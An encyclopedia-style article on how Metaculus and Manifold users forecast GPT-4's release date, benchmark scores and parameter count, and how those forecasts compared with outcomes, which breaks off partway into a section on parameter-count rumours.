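# Metaculus forecasts of GPT-4's release date, abilities and parameter count, 2020 to 2023

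## What Metaculus asked about GPT-4 and how its questions work

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and produce computer code. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. For almost two years before that, users of the forecasting site Metaculus tried to predict when it would appear, how large it would be, how much computation its training would take and how well it would do on standard tests. Their forecasts were numerical, so they can be compared with what happened where the answer became known.

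### GPT-3 and the expectation of a larger successor

GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3, came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. During training, a computer runs the network on text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of these corrections, the parameters store what the network has learned about language and the world.

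The parameter count became the usual shorthand for a model's size. *Scaling AI*, by the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, also measures size by the computation a model needs and the cost of that computation. It puts the rough line between small and large models at one billion parameters, partly because models far above that often do not fit on a single graphics chip.

OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, about thirteen times as many, and GPT-3 was about 117 times larger than GPT-2. A commenter on the forecasting question *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* later described the growth as a factor of ten per generation, which is close for the first step but far too low for the second. Repeating the smaller increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would give a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters, while repeating the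 larger one would give about 20 trillion.

People cared about GPT-4's parameter count because GPT-3 had kept most of GPT-2's design. GPT-3's new abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, came largely with scale, so a guess at GPT-4's size was also a guess at what it could do and what it would cost. It was also reasonable to expect growth. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models kept getting bigger until 2023, when the trend reversed.

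Forecasts about GPT-4 were partly forecasts of which model OpenAI would give that name, which was harder to predict than the models' growth. OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022, then the GPT-3.5 models and ChatGPT later that year (McAleese, 2023, *GPT-4 Predictions*). All of them improved on GPT-3, but OpenAI alone decided which model would be called GPT-4.

### How a question is written

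The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus. It resembles a prediction market, but users state probabilities directly instead of buying and selling shares. The site combines these forecasts and scores their accuracy.

According to Metaculus's help pages, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. The most important part of a question is its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as the answer and which sources decide it. A background section gives context, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. The question also needs a closing date, after which nobody can forecast. Once forecasting has begun, only administrators can edit the text, and they try not to change the resolution criteria.

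Metaculus gives some phrases a fixed meaning across the site. "Before 2025" means before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2025. A "credible source" can be a journalistic or academic article, a public statement from a body with direct knowledge of the matter, or other information that the balance of evidence supports, provided there is no significant controversy about whether it is correct. Unsourced claims on blogs and social media generally do not qualify. This definition matters for questions about figures that a company does not disclose, such as a model's parameter count.

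Metaculus asked two kinds of questions about GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions, each forecaster gives a single probability. On questions about a date or a quantity, each forecaster uses sliders to draw a curve over a range, higher where they think the answer is more likely to be. Each end of the range can be closed, which rules out answers beyond it, or open, which lets forecasters put some probability there. The range for the parameter question ran from 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, to 10 trillion, with both ends open.

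### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Metaculus's community prediction combines all users' forecasts on a question. The site hides it for a while after the question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. After that, everyone can see it, and forecasters can revise their forecasts as often as they like until the question closes.

To calculate the community prediction, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the weighted median of the probabilities. For a date or a quantity, it combines the forecasters' weighted probability curves and reports the median, the value the crowd thinks the answer is equally likely to fall below or above.

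Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than older ones. The earliest GPT-4 question had 37 forecasters. With that many, the newest forecast counts about 160 times as much as the oldest, and the six newest together hold about 46% of the total weight. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that roughly the square root of the number of forecasters must join or update before the prediction moves substantially, which is five to eight people for most of the GPT-4 questions. This keeps the prediction current when news arrives suddenly, but a small group could also shift it.

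A later question shows how to read the result. On the day after GPT-4's release, Metaculus opened a question about the next model. One saved copy of Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), from a time when 996 people had forecast, gives these figures:

- lower quartile: 1 May 2025
- median: 5 July 2025
- upper quartile: 30 September 2025
- after 15 May 2026, the end of the range: 4.3%

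The crowd gave a 25% chance to an announcement before 1 May and a 50% chance to one before 5 July. The interquartile range, which holds the middle 50% of the probability, ran from 1 May to 30 September. Another 25% lay in a long tail after 30 September, which the median alone does not show. Of that, 20.7 percentage points fell in the seven and a half months before the end of the question's range, and 4.3 points fell beyond it.

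OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which was inside the interquartile range and 33 days after that median. A later copy of the question, which the user H559 (2023) had written, has about 1,200 forecasters and a median of 14 August.

### Resolution, and what "Ambiguous" means

Once the answer is known, an administrator applies the criteria and records the result. For a date question, the result is the day events met the criteria, even if the proof arrives later. If a source named in the criteria has become defunct or inadequate, administrators try to find an equivalent, unless the question forbids it.

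Some questions cannot be given an answer, and Metaculus now separates two reasons for this. A question resolves "Ambiguous" when reality is unclear because reports conflict or the expected source no longer provides the information. Administrators "annul" a question when reality is clear enough but the wording does not say how to apply it. Before Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, "Ambiguous" covered both cases, so readers cannot tell from the label alone which problem an older question had.

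Either way, Metaculus scores no forecasts on the question, so the result is not evidence that the crowd was right or wrong. Three of the five GPT-4 questions listed below resolved as "Ambiguous".

### Scoring

Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. For a date or a quantity, it uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value instead. The site's *Scores FAQ* explains that this rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by entering what they really believe.

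Metaculus's Baseline score compares a yes-or-no forecast with a forecast of 50%, which earns zero. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and enters 80% earns 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it does not, so their expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or 28. Entering 90% instead would earn 85 or lose 232, which lowers the expected score to 21.6. The penalty for being wrong grows quickly above 90%. The Peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. These became the site's main scores only in late 2023. For most of the period when people were forecasting GPT-4, the site used "Metaculus points", which combined the same two comparisons.

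Scores are averages over time, so a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands. If the answer is known before the scheduled closing date, each remaining day scores zero. Without this rule, forecasters could raise their scores by giving "yes" a high probability early, when only a "yes" could settle the question, and lowering it later.

On Metaculus' *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?*, the last community prediction was 99.9% and the answer was yes, but the community's Baseline score was only 17.0 out of a possible 99.9. GPT-4's release early in the year probably explains the low score. If the question was due to run until the end of the year, the average included more than nine months of zeros.

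### The GPT-4 questions

The earliest GPT-4 question with a surviving page is *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021), which Matthew Barnett opened in June 2021. Seven months later, Tamay (2022) opened *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. It concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022) covers the same quantity in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations), and opened the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Metaculus' *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* covers the model's size.

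| Question | Author | Opened | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced? | Barnett | 18 June 2021 | 37 |
| How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4 (if it is released)? | Tamay | 19 January 2022 | 43 |
| If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used …? | Barnett | 29 November 2022 | 24 |
| In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4? | Not preserved | Not preserved | 151 |
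| If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have? | Not preserved | Not preserved | 70 |

Both missing opening dates can be narrowed down. The 2023 release question very probably belonged to a set of fifty that Metaculus published with the blogger Scott Alexander, since that set included a question on GPT-4's release. Metaculus's *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) began on 21 December 2022 and hid the community's forecasts until 10 January. Alexander decided the answers himself, which was a departure from the usual procedure. The parameter question opened between November 2022 and March 2023, judging by its number in Metaculus's sequence.

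No Metaculus question about GPT-4 can be documented from 2020, though it is unknown whether anyone opened one. *2020: Forecasting in Review*, a survey written at the end of that year, names GPT-3 as one of two especially impressive machine-learning systems and describes a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, but does not mention a GPT-4 question. This is weak evidence that there was none, since the survey was not meant to list every question on the site.

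### What survives of the record

The archived pages are snapshots that preserve different details. One copy of Tamay's question includes the author, the last community figure and the result. Another copy, Metaculus' *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022), lacks all three and has little beyond the dates and the number of forecasters. The parameter question's page has the quartiles but not the author or dates. The pages for the announcement date and both compute questions give a median but no interquartile range, so they don't show how widely the forecasts varied.

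All five have the same larger gaps. They lack the resolution criteria, so it is unclear what exactly counted as an "announcement" or which estimates of training compute were acceptable. They also lack the comments, where forecasters often explain their reasoning, and the curve showing how the community prediction moved over time.

Only the last figure remains, and its meaning depends on when forecasting stopped. Barnett's announcement question closed on 1 September 2021, so its figure dates from that summer, a year and a half before the release. Tamay's question stayed open until it resolved on 23 October 2023, and Barnett's compute question ran until 1 January 2025. The final medians on these two questions cannot be treated as predictions made before the release, because people could revise their forecasts for months after GPT-4 was out, using whatever outsiders had worked out by then.

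The best evidence of Metaculus users' forecast at a particular moment is a record someone made at the time. Early in 2023, before GPT-4's release, McAleese recorded the median release date and the probability that users gave to a later deadline.

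## When GPT-4 would be released

When Barnett's Metaculus question stopped taking forecasts on 1 September 2021, the median forecast was that OpenAI would announce GPT-4 on 21 August 2022, 354 days later. The announcement came after 559 days, so the median was 205 days too early.

Forecasters expected a longer gap before GPT-4 than between OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had released a new GPT every year from 2018 to 2020, but a median forecast of August 2022 put GPT-4 about 27 months after GPT-3. The actual gap was nearly 34 months. OpenAI spent part of that time turning GPT-3 into a product, and it had little competition. Jurassic-1, the first rival that outside developers could use through a public interface, appeared only in July 2021.

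### Why the 2021 question has no answer

Metaculus resolved Barnett's question as "Ambiguous" on 1 January 2023, ten weeks before the release. Without the resolution criteria, the reason can only be inferred. The most likely explanation is that the question had a deadline at the end of 2022 and GPT-4 had not been released by then. The title begins "If GPT-4 is created", and a conditional question normally has no answer when its condition fails. Barnett's later question about petaFLOPs has a deadline in its title, "before 2025", and it also resolved on a New Year's Day. If the question had been an ordinary date question with an open upper end, Metaculus could have instead recorded that the answer lay beyond the range.

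A deadline would change what the median means. Forecasters who knew that a release in 2023 would void the question had no reason to put any probability on that year. Their median would then be an estimate of when GPT-4 would come if it came before 2023. It would not show how likely they thought a later release was, so the 205 days could overstate their error. They did lean towards the end of the window, with half of the probability in the last 133 of the 487 days that remained when forecasting stopped.

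### The coincidence with the end of training

The median did match the month in which GPT-4 finished training, which OpenAI's launch video gave as August 2022. This match does not by itself show that the crowd correctly predicted when GPT-4 would exist, or that the forecast was wrong only because OpenAI held the model back. Some delay was useful to OpenAI. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a "post-training alignment process" that made the model more factual and better at behaving as its developers wanted.

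The crowd deserves little credit for this. The question was about an announcement, which could come months after training ended. By one recollection, GPT-3's training ended around December 2019, about five months before OpenAI published it. A forecaster who expected the same delay and an announcement in August 2022 would have expected training to end in about March, five months too early. A forecaster who expected no delay would have been right about when training ended but wrong about how OpenAI releases models. Without the comments, we can't know whether anyone reasoned in either of these ways. If the question did have a deadline, forecasters who thought GPT-4 would probably come late in the window would also have produced a median around late August.

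### The news that forecasters had

OpenAI said very little about GPT-4 in public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions at an online meetup for readers of Scott Alexander's blog on 5 September 2021 (JoshuaFox, 2021, *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup*). Barnett's question had closed four days earlier, so his remarks cannot have influenced its median. About 250 people attended the meetup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI first insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future*, and Altman later had a written summary removed.

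Most forecasters therefore learned of the remarks second-hand, and the notes were unreliable. One attendee complained that the notes turned careful answers into bold claims. For example, Altman had said that passing the Turing test was technically feasible but not worth the effort, and the notes presented this as something GPT-5 might do. At least one person who followed OpenAI closely came away thinking that work on GPT-4 was well advanced, but later estimated that training did not begin until about February 2022.

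No median is documented between September 2021 and February 2023, so it is impossible to say how far OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 moved the crowd's expected date.

The crowd's Baseline score of 17.0 on Metaculus's yes-or-no question about a release in 2023 allows a rough estimate of its forecasts before the release, because every later day scored zero. If scoring ran from 21 December 2022, when the contest began, to the end of 2023, the crowd must have earned about 77 points a day until the release on 14 March, equivalent to a steady forecast of 85%. If scoring started only on 10 January, when Metaculus stopped hiding the contest's community predictions, the figure is about 97%. Either way, most forecasters were confident by the start of the year that GPT-4 would come out in 2023.

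Forecasters were much less sure of the month. In an interview in January 2023, Altman said that GPT-4 would come out when OpenAI was confident that it could release it safely and responsibly. He added that OpenAI would release technology much more slowly than people would like. Listeners would naturally have expected a longer wait, since they could not have known that GPT-4 had finished training about five months earlier and would come out about two months later.

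In February, McAleese recorded that Metaculus gave GPT-4 a 50% chance of coming out by May and about a 93% chance by the end of 2023. The May median must come from another date question, since Barnett's had closed long before. GPT-4 came out seven to eleven weeks before that median date, depending on whether "by May" means the beginning or the end of the month.

This error was much smaller than the one in 2021, but the forecast was also much easier because the release was only about a month away. In mid-February 2023, the crowd expected to wait another two and a half to three and a half months. The actual wait was roughly a third as long as expected, whereas in 2021 it was about 1.6 times as long. The crowd had the right year by 2023, but it had no good information about OpenAI's launch plans.

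Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, supplied the next two clues. In February it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and said that the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. Many people suspected that this was GPT-4. Others thought that the improvement was too small, or that Microsoft might be using a reduced version to save money. On 9 March Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said at a company event that GPT-4 would come out the following week. OpenAI released it five days later.

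### Manifold's traders and their inside information

People also bet on the release date on Manifold, a play-money prediction market where the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, which a Manifold employee wrote shortly after the release, reports that traders were optimistic in late 2022 about an early release but became less so in January. Prices rose sharply in February, when Bing's chatbot appeared, and again after Braun's statement. A separate market on whether Bing's chatbot was GPT-4 stayed at 50–60%, although the answer was yes.

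The employee also reports meeting people at two social events in San Francisco who said they were trading on inside information. One had reportedly bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost because OpenAI delayed the launch. The trading accounts were anonymous, so the employee could not check whether these people had made the large "yes" bets that pushed prices up in February.

The price movements are weak evidence of insider trading. A trader who buys many shares at once drives up the price and pays more for each one. As the employee points out, a well-informed trader would make more money with a standing offer to buy at slightly above the current price, which would not cause a spike. The story of the losing trader, if true, also shows that inside information has limits, because a planned launch date can change.

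On Manifold, one confident trader with enough play money can move the price a long way, whereas the Metaculus forecast moves far only when several forecasters agree. A mistaken insider would therefore have less effect on Metaculus, but so would someone who really knew the date.

Metaculus and Manifold gave similar odds that GPT-4 would come out in 2023. McAleese's figure for Metaculus in February 2023 was about 93%. In *2023 Prediction Evaluations*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded his bets from the middle of that month. One of them, evidently about GPT-4 given his reasoning, pushed Manifold's price up to 91%. He spent 500 units of play money and made a profit of 58, which implies an average price of about 90%, so the price must have been slightly lower before he bought. Mowshowitz thought the trouble with Bing's chatbot would not stop OpenAI or Microsoft from going ahead. Looking back,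 he thought the right price had been above 95%.

Metaculus was also somewhat more accurate than Manifold across a wider set of questions. Nikos Bosse compared them on 64 questions that appeared on both sites, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (lower is better). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports average scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Bosse did not adjust for the number of forecasters on each question, so the difference may come from crowd size rather than from how the sites work.

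### Announced, released or available

Members of the public were already using GPT-4 through Bing in February 2023, without knowing it, while Metaculus users gave even odds that it would come out by May. The release date therefore depends on how the question is worded. If first public use counts, GPT-4 came out before McAleese recorded that forecast, but for a question about the announcement the date is 14 March, when OpenAI first said that GPT-4 existed.

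GPT-4's release date is later still if "available" means available to free users. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users access on 14 March 2023. The next day, TNTOutburst (2023) opened *When will OpenAI make the GPT-4 model available for free ChatGPT users?*, which resolved as 16 May 2024, fourteen months after the announcement. The last median forecast was 10 June 2024.

Later questions addressed this problem in their rules. Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* requires a broad, official release that is free or reasonably priced, and it excludes previews such as Microsoft's early access to GPT-4. It also covers the case where OpenAI chooses another name for the model. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* only requires OpenAI to announce the model and sell access to at least some users. Under both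 definitions, GPT-4 would have counted as released on 14 March 2023, but not through Bing's chatbot in February.

Metaculus had separate questions about when GPT-5 would be announced and when the public would get access to it. The second was lbiii's *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024). Both resolved to 17:00 on 7 August 2025.

### The forecasts for GPT-5 and GPT-6

Forecasts for GPT-5 depended heavily on what Altman said. In April 2023 he said that OpenAI was not training the model and "won't for some time". Manifold's probability of an early release dropped at once, though Astral Codex Ten noted that traders still did not expect a very long break. In December 2024, the Metaculus median was early July 2025, about a month too early. The last medians before the release were seven days too late on the announcement question and five days too late on lbiii's question.

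The crowd did much worse on GPT-6, with all the documented medians more than six months too late. exmateriae (2025) opened *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* on 22 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it over the following days, according to the announcement that Willison (2026) quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*. Those few days make little difference to the size of the error. The last documented median appears in a list of similar questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (2023).

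| Date of saved copy | Forecasters | Median | Interquartile range | Days too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 | 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 Nov 2026 – 29 Jan 2028 | 245 |
| October 2025 | 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 Sep 2026 – 15 Dec 2027 | 187 |
| November 2025 | 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 Oct 2026 – 16 Nov 2027 | 266 |

GPT-4 came out before the interquartile range in every row, so the crowd had given less than a 25% chance to a release that early. With so few forecasters, the median was unstable. It moved earlier by 58 days and then later by 79 days while the number of forecasters rose by only two.

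The long-range forecasts were too early for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and too late for GPT-6. Medians from just before a release are weak evidence of bias because they are almost certain to be late. Until a model comes out, attentive forecasters put all their probability on future dates. This explains the small errors just before GPT-5, and perhaps part of the error in February 2023.

In the largest errors, for GPT-4 in 2021 and GPT-6 in 2025, forecasters also correctly expected a change of pace but underestimated how large it would be. In 2021, OpenAI had been releasing a new GPT about once a year. Forecasters expected a gap of 27 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, partly because 15 had already passed, and the gap was nearly 34. By late 2025, the last two gaps had been about 34 and 29 months. Forecasters expected about 22 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6, and the gap was 13.

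## What GPT-4 would be able to do

No known Metaculus question from before GPT-4's release was about a specific ability of GPT-4. The documented forecasts are about the best score any AI model would reach on a test by a certain date, and GPT-4's scores happened to determine the answers. The only question found about a specific GPT-4 ability is Metaculus' *Will GPT-4 exhibit a capability jump for Leetcode questions before 2024?* (2023), which opened two days after the release. LeetCode is a website of programming puzzles. The 47 forecasters' final probability was 8%, and the answer was no.

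### Other questions opened after the release

The original GPT-4 knew little about events after September 2021. In *Will GPT-4 be updated to include training data* (2023), Metaculus users also forecast whether it would have data no more than a year old by 30 June 2023. The last forecast was 1%, and the answer was no.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI limit interactions with GPT-4 on ChatGPT due to model misbehavior* (2023) also ended at 1% and resolved as no. Microsoft had shortened conversations with Bing's chatbot in February because of misbehavior. The community's Baseline score was 87.7, which a steady forecast of about 8% would have earned, so the crowd doubted early on that OpenAI would follow Microsoft.

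The 69 forecasters on TNTOutburst's question about free access did less well, with a last median 25 days too late.

### The MMLU and MATH questions

On 4 July 2022, Metaculus opened two questions about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) covers MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) covers MATH, a set of high-school mathematics contest problems without multiple-choice answers. Both questions are about the highest accuracy reached by 30 June of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first eventually drew 47 forecasters and the second 60.

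The resolution criteria for MMLU are still available in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art"). They exclude models trained specifically on MMLU data. A model does not have to be public, but its score must appear in a published paper or an official announcement from an AI company. On MATH, a model may train on anything except the test problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, decides unclear cases.

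Steinhardt had commissioned the first forecasts on these benchmarks in 2021 from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Progress by June 2022 was far faster than Hypermind's forecasters expected. The background text of the Metaculus questions included this fact, so Metaculus users were warned from the start against forecasting too low.

The saved question pages don't include the 2022 medians or the results. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), published in July 2022, reports some of the medians alongside Steinhardt's own forecasts. For MATH in mid-2023, the Metaculus median was 74% and the upper quartile was 83%; he did not give the lower quartile. For MMLU, he wrote only that the crowd's forecast was similar to his own, which had a median of 82% and an interquartile range of 77% to 89%. A reader later gave the Metaculus median for MMLU as 83%.

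| Forecast for 30 June 2023, as of July 2022 | MMLU median | MATH median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | About 82–83% | 74% |
| Steinhardt | 82% | 73% |
| Hypermind | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| **Result** | **86.4%** | **69.6%** |

GPT-4 set the MMLU record at its release, with five example questions in the prompt and no special training for the test. OpenAI researchers set the MATH record with a version of GPT-4 that the public did not use, which they had trained further on mathematical text and step-by-step solutions. They reached 69.6% by generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer.

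The researchers gained about ten more points by training a second model to pick the best solution. That model had trained on some of the MATH test problems, so Steinhardt did not count the higher score. If he had, the score would have been close to 80%, and the Metaculus median would have been too low instead of too high.

### How Steinhardt made his forecast

Steinhardt's research group spent about an hour on the forecasts, partly extending past trends and partly listing improvements that someone was likely to make. The best MATH score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, by his estimate about 2.9 percentage points a month. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that speed:

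$$50.3 + 12 \times 2.9 \times 0.6 \approx 71\%$$

DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record, at 67.5%. Google's Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Steinhardt calculated that a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2%. Adding a year of somewhat slower progress gave 85%, and adding only the improvements he could name gave about 79%. He settled on 83%, then lowered that to 82% because he thought there was an 18% chance that nobody would publish a better language model within the year. GPT-4 was then within weeks of finishing its training.

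His reasoning was fairly accurate. He had expected general improvements to language models to drive MMLU scores, and GPT-4's gain on that test came mainly from scale. On MATH, he had overlooked that a larger model would usually also learn from more data. He attributed the largest share of the MATH gain, about eight points, to training on step-by-step solutions, a method he had not clearly considered.

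### Who forecast best

After the results were known, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself. The AI experts in a 2022 tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues came next, followed by the tournament's "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other subjects. Hypermind was last.

Hypermind ranked where it did because of MMLU, where its median was almost 14 points too low and the result was far outside its range. Steinhardt thought Hypermind did better than Metaculus on MATH, even though its median was slightly further from the result. Hypermind's MATH forecast was narrower and still included the result, so it had put more probability near the right answer.

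Hypermind's forecasters also had an extra month, until 14 August. Steinhardt had already publicly pointed out that their MMLU median was below what a combination of two existing models would score. One participant suspected that the platform's display of current scores lowered uninformed forecasters' estimates. That participant had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

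The evidence for the tournament's place in the ranking is weaker. Its participants forecast scores for 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt had no outcomes to check them against. He instead compared their 2024 forecasts with the Metaculus forecast of August 2023, made by people who had seen GPT-4. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which the superforecasters themselves had given a 5% chance. It gave a 30% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. For MATH, the chances were 25% for the superforecasters' 95th percentile and 15% for the experts'.

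Steinhardt was also grading his own forecasts, on two results. He looked at the Metaculus crowd's forecast before finishing his own, so the two were not independent. Seeing it led him to raise his MATH median from 71% to 73%, further from the eventual result of 69.6%.

### McAleese's forecast and the argument over its error

McAleese's forecast of February 2023 was about GPT-4 itself. He estimated from scaling trends that it would score 79.4% on MMLU, when the record was 75.2%. After the release, he put his error at 8.1%, which is the shortfall as a share of the true score:

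$$\frac{86.4 - 79.4}{86.4} \approx 8.1\%$$

He called this fairly accurate. A commenter objected that near the top of a scale, the number of mistakes matters more. McAleese had in effect predicted that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, but it got only 13.6% wrong:

$$\frac{20.6 - 13.6}{13.6} \approx 51\%$$

That is 206 expected mistakes per thousand questions, against 136 actual ones. McAleese replied that he wanted to measure how far the score was from his trend line, and that students with 91% and 99% would both get an A. But the student with 91% makes nine times as many mistakes, and in aviation even the difference between 99% and 99.99999% safe flights is enormous.

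Both calculations are correct, but the 8.1% makes the forecast look better than it was. By the same method, a forecast of no progress beyond the 75.2% record would have been only 13% off. McAleese expected GPT-4 to beat the record by 4.2 points, but it beat it by 11.2 points.

The Metaculus median from seven months earlier was closer. A forecast of 82% or 83% implies about 25% to 32% more mistakes than GPT-4 made. However, Metaculus users were forecasting the best score by any model, and there were another three and a half months after GPT-4's release for someone to beat it, which is a reason to forecast a higher score than for GPT-4 alone.

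### Image input and the "Monty Fall" puzzle

McAleese expected GPT-4 to handle only text, like GPT-3, but GPT-4 also accepts images. He predicted that it would take in up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which matched one version, while another could take in 32,768.

Other people predicted what GPT-4 would fail at. In the forum thread *What's the least impressive thing GPT-4 won't be able to do?*, one person was about 90% confident that GPT-4 could not learn an unfamiliar board game as complex as chess from written rules and play it as well as an average human beginner. No test of that prediction is documented.

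Manifold's traders made a clearer mistake on "Monty Fall", a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door then wins the car two times in three. In the variation, the host doesn't know where the car is and reveals the goat by falling over. LeoSpitz's later market, *Will GPT-5 get the Monty Fall problem correct?*, gives the puzzle's full wording.

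Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host is equally likely to fall into door 2 or door 3. The chance that the car is behind door 1 and the host reveals a goat behind door 3 is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. The chance that the car is behind door 2 and he reveals a goat behind door 3 is also 1/6, so switching gives no advantage. The odds stay equal even if he could have fallen into any of the three doors, because each chance becomes 1/9. Some traders disagreed, arguing that the wording turned the puzzle back into the original because the host falls into a door that the contestant did not pick.

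The price of "yes" in the GPT-4 market rose steadily before the release, but GPT-4 got the puzzle wrong. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* says the market "failed in spectacular fashion". Traders had seen Bing's chatbot answer correctly in its "precise" mode, and many expected GPT-4 to be more capable. Bing already ran on GPT-4, but with different settings, and commenters could not establish what those settings changed. One commenter found that GPT-4 corrected itself every time when asked whether it was sure. The GPT-5 market counts only the first answer, and if the GPT-4 market did too, traders were betting on a single response as well as on the model's ability.

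### Whether language models surprised forecasters

In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence argued that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. The 2021 forecasts strongly support this. Hypermind's forecasters expected the best MMLU score in June 2022 to be 57%, but it was 67.5%. On MATH, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50.3%. Steinhardt's expectations for MATH had been even lower than theirs.

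One forecast from 2021 was closer. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on WikiText-103* (2021) concerns perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The forecast was 15.5 when forecasting closed in April 2021, and the result almost two years later was 14.8. But the question excluded models trained on extra data, so it left out the GPT series, whose progress came mainly from such data.

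For 2023, the claim fits Hypermind's MMLU forecast and probably the tournament superforecasters' forecasts. It does not fit the Metaculus and Steinhardt forecasts, which were a few points too low on MMLU and a few points too high on MATH. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that researchers' benchmark forecasts had improved.

The blog's better evidence for 2023 is about practical tasks. In mid-2022, machine-learning experts surveyed by the research group AI Impacts thought it would take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. According to the blog, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. So someone could predict an MMLU score of 82% without realising what a model with that score would be useful for.

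Metaculus forecasts were also less accurate over a longer period. In July 2022, the median forecast for the best MATH score in mid-2025 was 88%. The record had reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

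## How large GPT-4 would be, and why the question could not be settled

Anyone with access to GPT-4 could test its abilities, but outsiders had no way to count its parameters. A forecast about its size could be settled only if OpenAI published the number or someone leaked it.

The Metaculus question *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020) opened on 21 July 2020, eleven months before Barnett's question about the announcement, and stopped taking forecasts on 8 July 2021. The final median forecast was 3.6 trillion parameters, with an interquartile range of 1.4 to 8.9 trillion. The 110 forecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a model smaller than GPT-3 and 2.4% to one with more than 50 trillion parameters. This is the only Metaculus median for GPT-4's size that can be dated to before the model's release.

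A model of 3.6 trillion parameters would have been about 21 times the size of GPT-3. The crowd therefore expected somewhat faster growth than from GPT to GPT-2 (13 times) and much slower growth than from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (117 times).

The question resolved as "Ambiguous" on 1 January 2023, the same day as Barnett's announcement question. OpenAI's later secrecy cannot be the reason, because GPT-4 had not yet been released. The shared date is further evidence that both questions had a deadline at the end of 2022.

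### Rumours of 100 trillion parameters

Much larger estimates also circulated. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, based on conversations with OpenAI, and that it was several years away. The article, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, described Cerebras's plans to run models of record size, so Feldman had a commercial interest in enormous models. Another rumour put GPT-4 at 32 trillion parameters.

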